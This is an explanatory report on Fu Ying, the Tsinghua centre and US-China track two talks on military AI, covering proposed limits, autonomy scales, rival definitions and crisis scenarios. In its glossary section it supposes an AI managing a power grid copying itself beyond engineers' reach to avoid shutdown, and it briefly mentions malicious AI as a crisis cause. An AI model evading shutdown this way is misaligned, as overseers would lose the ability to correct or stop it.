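# Chinese former officials on AI security and restraint between the United States and China

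## Who are the Chinese former officials writing about AI, and how do they reach American readers?

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and the armed forces of both countries are building it into their weapons and planning. Since 2019, a few retired Chinese officials have argued in public for restraint, meaning that each state should not build or use some AI capabilities, or should limit how it uses them, alone or by agreement. They write much of this for foreign readers, and about twice a year some of them or their colleagues meet American former officials and scholars to discuss the subject. The best known of them is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

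### Fu Ying and the Tsinghua centre

Fu joined China's foreign ministry in 1978 and worked mainly on Asia. She served with the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992, became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998 and took over the ministry's Asian department in 2000. She was then ambassador to Australia (2004–2007) and the United Kingdom (2007–2009), and from 2009 to 2013 she was a vice minister, first for Europe and then for Asia. Her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*, lists no technical posts.

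After leaving the ministry in 2013, Fu spent five years as chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and as the legislature's spokesperson. She was then the committee's vice-chair, a post that the Paris Peace Forum dates to 2018–2023, so she was still a legislator when she wrote her first essays on AI. The author's note that American readers saw under *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes her as chair of the Tsinghua centre and a former vice minister, but does not mention the legislature.

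Her interest in AI slightly predates the centre. In July 2018 she chaired panels at the World Peace Forum, a conference that Tsinghua organises. The American analyst Lora Saalman, who spoke on several of them, took the presence of such a senior figure as a sign that the discussions "were not purely academic" (EastWest Institute, *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*). Tsinghua opened CISS on 7 November that year. One of the centre's two stated aims is to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers (CISS, *Research*).

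CISS's *Support Us* describes the centre as a university think tank that is funded mainly by donations, and invites outsiders to commission research. Its present director, Da Wei, and most of his deputies are professors of international relations. But a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads the management committee, and CISS says that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". The centre is neither a government office nor a private institute in the American sense, and both facts bear on how to read what its people publish.

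Zhou Bo, a fellow of the centre, is a retired senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army who often explains Chinese military policy to foreign audiences. He told the BBC that China "has no intention of policing the world, unlike the United States", according to the centre's summary of the interview, *Zhou Bo in BBC interview*.

Few Chinese former officials write about AI, and most Chinese texts on AI and security come from academics who never held office. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection the centre published in June 2026, has five authors, all academics or researchers. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the centre, also speaks as a scholar. He told the newsletter Pekingnology that losing control of AI worried him more than misuse did. Foreign readers tend to listen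 to a former vice minister, by contrast, because they suppose she knows what Beijing would accept. That is a reasonable guess, but her career alone cannot confirm it.

### Track two dialogue

Much of what Fu has written on AI grew out of a track two dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without representing their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, opened the dialogue, on AI and national security, in October 2019. Fu helped lead it with John Allen, a retired four-star US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. The first round took place in Beijing, the second in Munich in February 2020, and the third online because of the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia, both private, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*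 (2024).

The talks have continued through two changes of American president. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, brought together more than 40 people from the two teams, according to CISS (2026). Speakers at the previous round, in Dubai, included Da Wei and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Those two are fairly typical of the people who attend, with university researchers on the Chinese side and a mix of scholars and people who have worked in government on the American side.

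Governments have two reasons to tolerate private citizens discussing their weapons with a rival, according to R. David Edelman, an American participant in the talks who once worked in government. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with his colleague Ryan Hass, he said that officials keep "total deniability", so they can drop an idea from the talks if it is badly received at home and adopt it if it looks useful. He also said that people in office don't have time to spend a hundred hours discussing one problem or write fifty-page studies of each part of it, so they rely on outsiders to explore it first.

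Such a dialogue cannot bind anyone. Its participants cannot promise to keep a weapon out of service or open a military laboratory to inspectors. Allen wrote in 2020 that the shared understandings belonged to the experts and not necessarily to their governments. Edelman conceded that a track two group can never claim better access than the diplomats have and can at most hope to bring better ideas. The work is also slow. Hass recalled meetings that seemed to produce nothing, followed by others that made a lot of progress at once.

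Hass defines the participants as former officials and experts without a government affiliation. That definition fits the Americans in the early rounds better than it fits Fu, who sat in the legislature until 2023. A looser format, track 1.5, openly admits serving officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing in August 2026 that included Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Official dialogue on AI, which involves only the two governments, is a separate channel that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to reopen.

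### From closed rooms to print

Fu has explained why she wants foreigners to read her. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), she attributed part of the American fear of China to a misreading of Beijing's 2017 plan for AI, which she said aimed to make China "a" global innovation centre, not the only one. She recommended that China translate its major documents properly when it releases them and correct misunderstandings quickly.

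Brian Tse and Jeffrey Ding translated her April 2019 Chinese paper into English. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, quotes her repeatedly and is available from the Stanley Center, an American foundation. Otherwise, she has relied on four outlets to reach English readers.

*Noema*, the magazine that published the 2020 essays by Fu and Allen on military AI, is the most American of these outlets. It covers subjects from philosophy to geopolitics for readers with a general interest in ideas. Its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, also helped to organise and pay for the talks, and the essays were their first public results. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, is read by business people, diplomats and foreigners who follow China. It covered the *Noema*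 essays in a news story by Zheng, *China-US relations*, and published an essay by Fu in February 2025. *China-US Focus* is an English and Chinese website for people who work on relations between the two countries, and most of its writers on AI come from universities and think tanks. *Horizons*, a foreign-policy journal from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, is read mostly by specialists.

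None of the four is a mass-market American newspaper. Fu writes for people who already follow foreign affairs, some of whom advise governments or used to serve in them. The dialogue has occasionally tried to reach a wider public, for example with an open event at Brookings in January 2025. Xu (2025) covered the event for the state newspaper *China Daily* in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. Participants also publish jointly. Sisson wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with members of both delegations.

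Chinese former officials have made fewer separate arguments about AI than their number of publications suggests, because outlets republish Fu's speeches as essays. In November 2019 Fu spoke about AI at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, on a panel with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The speech became her *China-US Focus* essay a month later, and CISS posted a Chinese version the following April, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2020). On 10 February 2025 she spoke at a side event of the AI summit in Paris (CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). The *South China Morning Post* published that speech as an essay, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), and *China-US Focus* printed its main points. *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu's essay in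 *Horizons*, returns to the 2019 panel and repeats, nearly word for word, the claim made there that neither country can monopolise technological progress.

### Five terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One such system could both keep a company's accounts and design its next product, whereas a "narrow" system does one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising faces. Writers define AGI differently. In 2019 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association tied it to "an autonomous consciousness" like that of the human brain. Lu Chuanying, a contributor to the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, requires only a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across fields. A machine could meet Lu's definition without meeting the older one, so two writers who disagree about how near AGI is may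 be using different definitions.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work. An example would be a system that settled in a week a scientific question the best laboratories had worked on for decades, and could do the same in almost any other field. A machine that beats every human at chess does not qualify if it outperforms people only at chess.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a program that manages a power grid might copy itself to computers that engineers cannot reach before they try to shut it down. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even authors who discuss the risk at length seldom define control first. The two teams in the dialogue have tried to define it, with slightly different results. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American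 experts say control is lost when humans cannot direct or oversee a system. In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military-law scholar Li Qiang also includes a failure of oversight, but adds systems that do not run according to the objectives people intended. Read literally, Li's wording would cover an ordinary malfunction that an operator could quickly fix.

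A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If China gave its coastal missile batteries AI software so that they could react faster to an attack, American commanders might fear a faster first strike and speed up their own systems, leaving both sides less time to think. Allen wrote in 2020 that such a dilemma was already growing as each country watched the other develop AI-enabled weapons. These are weapons or military systems in which AI helps to find, select or strike targets or advises the people who decide.

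A confidence-building measure is a modest step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. Two navies might agree to warn each other before testing uncrewed vessels in the same waters, or set up a hotline for accidents. Neither navy gives up weapons, which is why rivals can often agree on such steps when they cannot agree on arms limits.

### Main texts, 2019–2026

- 10 April 2019: *A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of AI on International Relations*, Fu's paper in a Chinese academic journal.
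- 17 December 2019: *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu's New Economy Forum speech as an essay in *China-US Focus*.
- 20 February 2020: CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), the first of the centre's research reports, on AI and the international order.
- 17 December 2020: *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, paired essays by Fu and Allen in *Noema*.
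- 5 April 2024: *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Brookings' account of the first five years of talks.
- 30 August 2024: *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American team's definitions, with additions in March 2025 and January 2026.
- 12 February 2025: *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu's Paris speech in the *South China Morning Post*.
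- September 2025 or later: *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu's essay in *Horizons* on Kissinger's last questions about AI and on Chinese policy.
- 28 December 2025: *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, Li Qiang's entry on loss of control for the Chinese team.
- June 2026: *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, five essays by Chinese researchers.

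## What did Fu Ying and John Allen propose for military AI in 2020?

In paired *Noema* essays in December 2020, Fu and Allen proposed that China and the United States agree on limits for AI-enabled weapons before their armed forces came to depend on them. They wanted such weapons to comply with the existing law of war and stay under human oversight, but neither asked for a ban. They also hoped the two governments would discuss which targets and data should be off limits. Fu and Allen had kept the talks behind the essays confidential until then.

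Before the third round of those talks, in October 2020, the two teams split into groups, researched separate questions and exchanged their findings, according to CISS (2020). Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, led the Chinese researchers. They included an engineer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics.

Fu's background was in diplomacy. Allen had commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, so he knew the subject from the perspective of people who order strikes.

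### Fu's case for limits without a ban

Fu rejects a blanket ban on weapons that can find and kill people on their own. Some experts want one because they think no machine should hold power over human life, and Fu does not dispute that moral point. But she argues that the world will not agree on a ban, that negotiations would drag on, and that militarization is "all but inevitable" at the present pace of development. She says countries should therefore apply the law they already accept to AI-enabled weapons and cooperate to reduce the risks.

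Supporters of a ban reject that premise. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty against such weapons and new law to keep the use of force under human control. In its view, a state that calls these weapons inevitable is excusing its own decision to build them.

Events since 2020 support Fu's forecast better than her explanation of it. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", the United States also worked to weaken the text, and the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal force. The 128 member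 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

Six years after Fu wrote, there is still no treaty, and talks have indeed been slow. But most states in Geneva wanted binding rules, and a few military powers obstructed them. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Fu's side could answer that a treaty without the strongest armies would leave out the weapons that matter most. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, took a similar view in a lecture at Tsinghua. According to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, he called for pragmatic dialogue because a global convention remained unlikely in the short term.

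One draft in Geneva described the future instrument mainly as a way to "clarify" or "codify" the law that states already have, with new rules only "where necessary". Løvold counts that wording among the concessions that stripped the proposal of much of its substance. Fu's preference for existing law is open to a similar criticism, because her essay starts from much the same position and goes further only where she adds to that law.

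She bases those additions on three technical dangers. One is that attackers may be unable to contain a strike. Fu doubts that existing AI can reliably distinguish military from civilian targets and also limit indirect damage, and she fears that a strike which spreads too far could escalate a conflict. The United States has argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons can spare civilians by making strikes more precise. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in a Chinese-language report for the Tsinghua centre, contrasts that argument with the view of Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield that such a weapon cannot read intentions and might kill a civilian who had merely picked up a gun. Both claims can be true, since a drone can precisely hit a person it has wrongly identified as a target.

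Fu also worries about the large sets of examples that engineers use to train these systems. Biased examples produce biased advice, and an enemy could plant false ones. If a system then reported tanks where there were only lorries, commanders might move troops in response to a threat that did not exist.

Fu calls getting people and machines to work together the "ultimate challenge". Machines lack intuition, emotion and a sense of responsibility, she writes, and people often cannot tell how a system reached its answer. For example, an officer might have one minute to accept or reject a system's label of "hostile" on an approaching ship, with no way to find out why the system applied it. Either decision could make a crisis worse.

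Fu therefore asks states to limit the damage that AI-enabled strikes can do and to set a minimum level of human involvement. She would also prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this rule would forbid every decision aid now in use, because Fu herself says that AI cannot reproduce human responsibility. She probably means systems whose designers have ignored risk, but an arms negotiator would need a much more precise definition.

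Under Fu Ying's proposed rules, armies should collect training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately, and watch for tampering with the data or the targets themselves. Quantity alone would not help much, because a million peacetime pictures may not show what a radar looks like under camouflage nets and smoke.

Outsiders could not easily check whether an army was following these rules. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but counting algorithms and working out what each can do is "quite another" matter, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Fu later passed on a similar warning from Kissinger and his co-authors that people can develop and run AI programs on any networked computer.

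The objection weakens some of her rules more than others. An army that trains its targeting software badly wastes its own missiles and endangers its own troops, so it has reason to check its data even if nobody inspects it. But it has no such reason to leave an enemy's data alone, since corrupting that data could help it win a war. This would be done in secret, so a promise not to do it offers little assurance without inspection. Engineers have not solved the underlying problem either. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2026), reporting on unofficial talks between Chinese and European experts, still list biased algorithms, opacity and poisoned data among the main technical risks.

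### Five levels of autonomy

The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by how much they do without people. Fu lists five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She does not define them, but the last four names match those engineers use for self-driving cars, which gives a rough idea of how a scale for weapons might work.

In a partially automated car, the driver must watch the road throughout. A conditionally automated car lets the driver look away until it signals for help. A highly automated car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as on mapped roads in good weather, and a fully automated car needs no driver anywhere. By analogy, a partially automated missile battery would track aircraft while an officer watched and decided on each shot. A fully automated battery would choose and attack targets with nobody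 on duty.

Fu hopes that clear levels would help states secure a role for humans. States could allow some levels, restrict others and forbid the highest, though she does not say where she would draw the line. Scholars have suggested various schemes for grading AI weapons. According to Zhu, most would prohibit machines that can both evolve and attack people on their own, and most would keep AI out of nuclear weapons.

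Such a scale is weak because it describes the machine but leaves out the quality of human judgment. Two officers could have identical partially automated systems. One has ten minutes for each target and a second source of information. The other approves a target every twenty seconds, because the system has been right all week and the queue is long. Both weapons would be at the same level on the scale, but only the first officer is really deciding anything. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in a Chinese-language report on the UN talks, describe wide disagreement among governments over what form human control should take and how much is necessary.

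One argument for the scale is that negotiators have to start with something they can test. Engineers can find out what a drone does when nobody is operating it, but they have no instrument to measure how carefully an operator thinks. This argument is fair for a weapon on a test range, but once the weapon is in service, a software update could move it up two levels without changing its appearance.

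### Allen's case for acting early

Allen writes less about the machines and more about what two rival armies might do with them. He says both teams valued the dialogue chiefly as a way to learn how the other country reaches decisions on AI-enabled weapons. He then lists four topics and puts each as a question:

- Off-limits targets: should AI-enabled weapons be barred from some targets, or from whole "AI-free zones"?
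- Proportionality and human oversight: how can countries use limits on force, and people in charge of the machines, to stop a clash from escalating by accident?
- Off-limits data: should countries restrict the data on which they train weapons, and agree not to corrupt each other's data so that a system takes civilian targets for military ones?
- Norm-building: what part should the United States and China play in writing international norms and reducing risk?

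The teams did not answer most of these questions, but they affirmed three points. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction and proportionality, and their developers and operators should be trained to ensure this and held responsible for it. Second, the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, the two sides should keep talking, and they did so in meetings and joint papers.

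Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Neither principle is new, so agreeing that both still apply when militaries use AI was a modest step. Allen also reports that both teams worried that machine-learning systems fail in ways their makers do not foresee. Both teams wanted more testing and more research into AI whose reasoning people can follow.

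Allen's wording on oversight is looser than the wording in CISS's October notice. He used the word "appropriate", which leaves each army to judge how much oversight is enough. CISS said the participants agreed that there should "always be human supervision" throughout an AI system's decision-making.

His main argument is that limits on AI weapons get harder to agree on with every year of delay. Governments began a serious debate on cybersecurity only after the world had built its networks and attackers had learned to exploit them. In 2020 he thought AI weapons were at an earlier stage, "relatively immature" and not yet widely deployed. Once an army has written a weapon into its plans and doctrine, giving it up leaves a gap, and the money already spent makes the army even less willing to do so. Meanwhile, its rival is building something to match.

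Fu drew the same lesson from history at a Tsinghua forum the day after the essays appeared. She said that consensus on governing nuclear weapons had come too late and that cybersecurity had lacked early rules. According to CISS (2020), she suggested an international committee on AI modelled on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear dangers since the 1950s.

In the nuclear example, Washington and Moscow eventually agreed on limits, long after they had deployed thousands of warheads. Allen claims only that late limits are harder to get, so this does not refute him, but it shows that a missed opportunity need not be the last. He does not discuss a weakness of early limits, which is that negotiators have to describe a weapon that hardly exists yet and may describe the wrong one.

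Allen's remark about immaturity was reasonable at the time. In April 2020, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020) found that Chinese weapons advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" built on existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles, and that outsiders could not easily judge how sophisticated they were. The war in Ukraine has since made the remark outdated. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre 2024) recounts that in 2023 the Ukrainian drone company Saker said it had fielded a fully autonomous weapon. *Killer robots* (Foulkes 2026) reports that by November 2026 humanitarian groups were warning that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy. On Allen's own reasoning, negotiators now have a harder task than in 2020, because they must ask armies to give up things they already use.

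### Where the emphasis differs

Fu worries mostly about defective machines and the law, while Allen worries about speed, rivalry and accidents between two armed forces. Fu calls militarization all but inevitable, and Allen says a "runaway arms race is not inevitable". These statements are compatible because countries can adopt a weapon without racing each other to build the most of it.

They also mean different things by proportionality. Fu cites the UN Charter, under which a state acting in self-defence must keep its force in line with the attack it has suffered. Allen means the rule for individual strikes once a war has begun. A war can pass Fu's test as a whole and still include a strike that fails Allen's. According to CISS, Li Bin, who presented the Chinese team's work at the Tsinghua forum, mentioned both bodies of law and wanted designers to build the basic norms of both into the weapons.

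Fu writes at length about her own government, citing Xi Jinping's call at the G20 for a meeting on AI, foreign minister Wang Yi's initiative on data security and a 2018 white paper on technical standards. These support her claim that China is willing to cooperate, but none of them is about weapons, and they don't show that the Chinese army would accept limits. Allen cites no American policy.

Allen was not against arming with AI either. In July 2020 he and his Brookings colleague Darrell West published an article whose title urged America to bring AI "into the fight to win — with caution". According to Zhu, they warned that AI could leave almost no time for human decisions and make a crisis in the South China Sea hard to control. Allen evidently wanted the United States to have these weapons and also to agree with China on how to use them.

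In their essays, Fu and Allen discussed only conventional weapons and general principles, and neither addressed nuclear command. Gardels, *Noema*'s editor, called nuclear command a growing concern in his introduction, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. The U.S. and Chinese presidents addressed it in a 2024 statement.

### A radar beside a dam

A hypothetical case shows how much the proposals would settle in practice. Suppose two countries are at war, and one has put a radar on a ridge 300 metres from a large dam. Thousands of people live in the valley below. The radar guides missiles against aircraft across the region. The other country sends twelve small drones, each carrying a few kilograms of explosive. The drones search the area together, recognise the radar by its shape and signal, choose an approach and dive. An officer can call them back while the radio link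 holds, but the defenders are jamming it.

A rule on off-limits targets would settle this case only if it protected the area around a target as well as the target itself. Fu later wrote that the joint project sought to prohibit the use of AI weapons against civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. A ban on attacking dams would not cover these drones, because they are aiming at a radar near the dam. An AI-free zone one kilometre wide around the dam would prohibit the attack, and the attacker would have to use another weapon or leave the radar alone. The zone would also give the defender a reason to put more radars there. Neither Fu nor Allen chooses between the two kinds of rule.

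Existing treaty law goes further than a list of targets. Article 56 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also covers military targets near a dam, as the legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains in the second part of *Attacking Dams* (2022), a series from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. Attackers may not strike such a target if the strike may release the water and cause severe civilian losses. The protection lapses if the target gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A radar that guides missiles across a region probably meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the attacker could jam the radar instead.

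But the treaty would not govern a war between China and the United States, because only China has joined it and Article 56 binds a member only against an enemy that is also a member. According to the Lieber Institute series, the United States has long opposed the article because its commanders want to keep the option of attacking power stations. The existing law Fu appeals to therefore provides no agreed rule for this case between the two countries she most wants to bring together.

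The principles that both teams affirmed apply to both countries. The radar is a military target, so the strike passes the test of distinction if the drones identify it correctly. Proportionality depends on the facts. A few kilograms of explosive won't breach a large dam, so the strike is probably lawful, but it may not be if the water is high and a stray drone could wreck the floodgates. As Montazzoli (2022) points out in *Damned If You Do*, attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the chance of releasing the water. For instance, the drones could approach from the side away from the dam. An officer can weigh all this before launch, but Fu doubts that a machine can do so if the situation changes while the drones are in the air.

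If people must supervise the system throughout, the attack has to end when jamming cuts the radio link. But if oversight need only be "appropriate", the attacker can say it was enough that an officer chose the radar from a recent photograph.

The autonomy scale does little to settle whether the strike is allowed. The drones would probably count as highly automated, but Fu attaches no rule to that level. States would have to agree on something more exact, such as a ban on highly automated weapons near dams.

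Rules on data would affect whether the drones hit the right object, but not whether the attacker may send them. Good training data makes the drones less likely to mistake a mast on the dam for the radar. An enemy could make that mistake more likely by poisoning the data, possibly without anyone finding out until afterwards. At the Tsinghua forum, Chinese experts suggested a "traffic light" rule that would restrict AI-enabled weapons to fully identified military targets, according to CISS. The radar would get a green light because the rule classifies each object separately, so the dam 300 metres away would not affect the result.

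Even a clear prohibition can fail, whether or not AI is involved. In March 2017 US forces struck the Tabqa Dam in Syria, which was reportedly on a no-strike list. According to press reports that Schmitt describes in the first part of the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022), the unit that called in the strike used a procedure meant for emergency self-defence, which bypassed the usual approval. Li Bin's idea of building the law into the weapon might help, because engineers could program drones to stay out of a fixed area around every large dam. But commanders who expect emergencies would probably ask for an override, and neither Fu nor Allen discusses who should be allowed to use one.

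## What have the Chinese and American participants worked out since 2020?

Since Fu and Allen published their essays in 2020, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have agreed on a few principles, published paired glossaries of AI terms and drafted ideas for preventing AI from setting off a military crisis. They have not written joint rules. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds of talks, according to the CISS introduction to Xiao and colleagues.

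### From principles to definitions

In April 2024 Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl summarised the first nine rounds for Brookings. Two of the shared understandings they listed, on the law of war and human oversight, date from 2020. They also reported a new one, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be accountable for it. The two presidents endorsed much the same principle in November 2024.

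CISS published its own account a day later, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), with a different list of agreed points. The experts agreed to watch for AI that changes unpredictably, for biased algorithms, and for hackers and terrorists who get hold of the technology. They also set up a working group to simulate typical military uses of AI and draw rules from the results. CISS does not mention nuclear weapons. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS have both since praised the presidents' statement, so the Chinese team may well have agreed on the nuclear point.

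The same account names 17 members of the Chinese team. Two of them, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who worked at China's National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot tell how close the whole team is to the government.

Hass and Kahl also wanted the two governments to discuss AI-aided attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, as well as faked videos. They asked, for example, which channel a government should use to explain itself when a fake from one country starts to spread in the other. The two teams have since taken up many other subjects, and their fourteenth round covered loss of control, nuclear and biological security, and the misuse of AI by non-state groups, according to CISS. But they have made little progress on faked videos. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who contributed to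 the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" and usually comes up as an accusation.

### Words the two sides define differently

A working group on terminology met by video in August and September 2023. At the second meeting, the experts discussed 25 terms on both sides' lists and planned to publish a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023). Each team instead published its own. Hass and Kahl explain that the teams did not want a "lowest common denominator" and chose to compare the definitions each government's agencies already used. That was probably the better choice, because compromise wording would have hidden the disagreements that matter most in an emergency.

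CISS published the Chinese team's glossary in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Xu, Zhang and two professors from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology helped draft it. Each side defined nine more terms, all about risk, at a round in Munich in February 2025, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

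"Autonomous weapon" is the clearest case of a word with two meanings. The American experts in Brookings use the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. It remains autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quote a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" ones, which people can stop at any time, and "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

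- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and extends its own functions in ways people cannot predict.

Read literally, the definition of an unacceptable weapon requires all five characteristics. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict them. Suppose both governments promised to keep autonomous weapons out of a disputed strait, and China then sent drones that chose their own targets but could be recalled by an officer on shore. American commanders would think China had broken its promise, while Chinese commanders who had understood the promise to cover only unacceptable weapons would think they had kept it, and each side would think the other was lying when it protested.

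Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part in another unofficial series of US-China talks. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024).

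The teams also differ over "meaningful human control". The Americans take it to mean that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. The army must also have tested the weapon and trained the people who use it. The Chinese experts say the phrase is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that a human confirms the system's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and again just before it strikes.

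An attack can meet one definition and fail the other. If an officer studies a valley carefully and then launches a drone to find and destroy a known radar there, the attack may satisfy the American definition, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target just before the strike. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without looking at the evidence may satisfy the Chinese definition but fails the American one. If an aircraft went down and a government announced that its forces had kept meaningful human control, the other government would need to ask exactly what the officer had done.

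The two sides differ less over "decision point." The American experts define it as a time and place at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent and instead describe a process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do. An American negotiator asking for "a human at every decision point" would probably mean the officer on the spot, whereas a Chinese counterpart might think of a chain that starts several ranks higher. In a ten-minute crisis, it would matter a great deal whether the officer on the spot or someone higher in the chain had the authority to stop.

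Li Qiang's entry for CISS discusses loss of control using two tests that international law applies to armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it pays, trains or equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy. The choice of test would matter for a drone that picks its own targets. Nobody directly orders its individual strikes, so under the "effective control" test it would be outside its owner's control even when it worked perfectly.

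### How a false alarm becomes a crisis

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by the two delegations, dates from the second half of 2025. Xiao Qian's response in it mentions the American AI Action Plan of that July, and CISS posted the response on 18 November. The paper does not state a joint position. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a way to think about crises, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao each respond under their own names. Kahl is the only former official among the four.

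Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis begins with a technical failure or with a government's use of an AI-enabled system. She lists three kinds of technical failure:

- an error in the AI model that engineers can identify
- an error they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or the AI itself is malicious
- natural interference that distorts a signal, including interference from space

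Her four kinds of use are:

- deliberate disruption, such as flooding a rival's sensors with false data
- deliberate destruction, by cyberattack or physical force
- accidental or unauthorised disruption
- accidental or unauthorised destruction

A hypothetical case shows how the phases connect. One country sends forty ships and several hundred drones to sea for a night exercise. Its neighbour watches them with an AI system that sorts radar and satellite data and passes warnings directly to coastal air defences.

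The crisis starts when the system labels the exercise an attack. Its makers trained it on smaller exercises, all held in daylight, so its training data included nothing like this one. The cause was an identifiable error if engineers can later trace the mistake to those examples, and an unidentifiable error if they never find out why the system raised the alarm. If a solar storm had garbled the satellite data, the cause would be natural interference.

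In the action phase, the warning puts an air-defence battery into automatic mode, and the battery shoots down a patrol aircraft with a crew of eight. The first country must then decide whether to search for survivors and pull its ships back, destroy the battery, or retaliate somewhere else. If it sends thirty aircraft to look for the crew, the neighbour's system may label them a second wave, which would start the sequence again.

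Sisson's list of causes is useful to investigators, but the country that lost the aircraft could not use it right away, because a software error, an officer who exceeded orders and a deliberate attack would all have looked the same to its commanders. The participants in the talks that Shanahan joined tested this problem in a role-play about two invented countries, in which a weapon killed a foreign pilot because its algorithm had failed. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that they quickly concluded "nobody's going to believe either side" in such a case, and that the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles. That is one American's account of what the Chinese thought, but the problem would exist whichever country's weapon misfired.

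Governments could try to prevent such a crisis, for instance by announcing exercises in advance, and prepare to limit the damage if one happens. They cannot do everything at once, so Sisson describes three ways of ranking the dangers.

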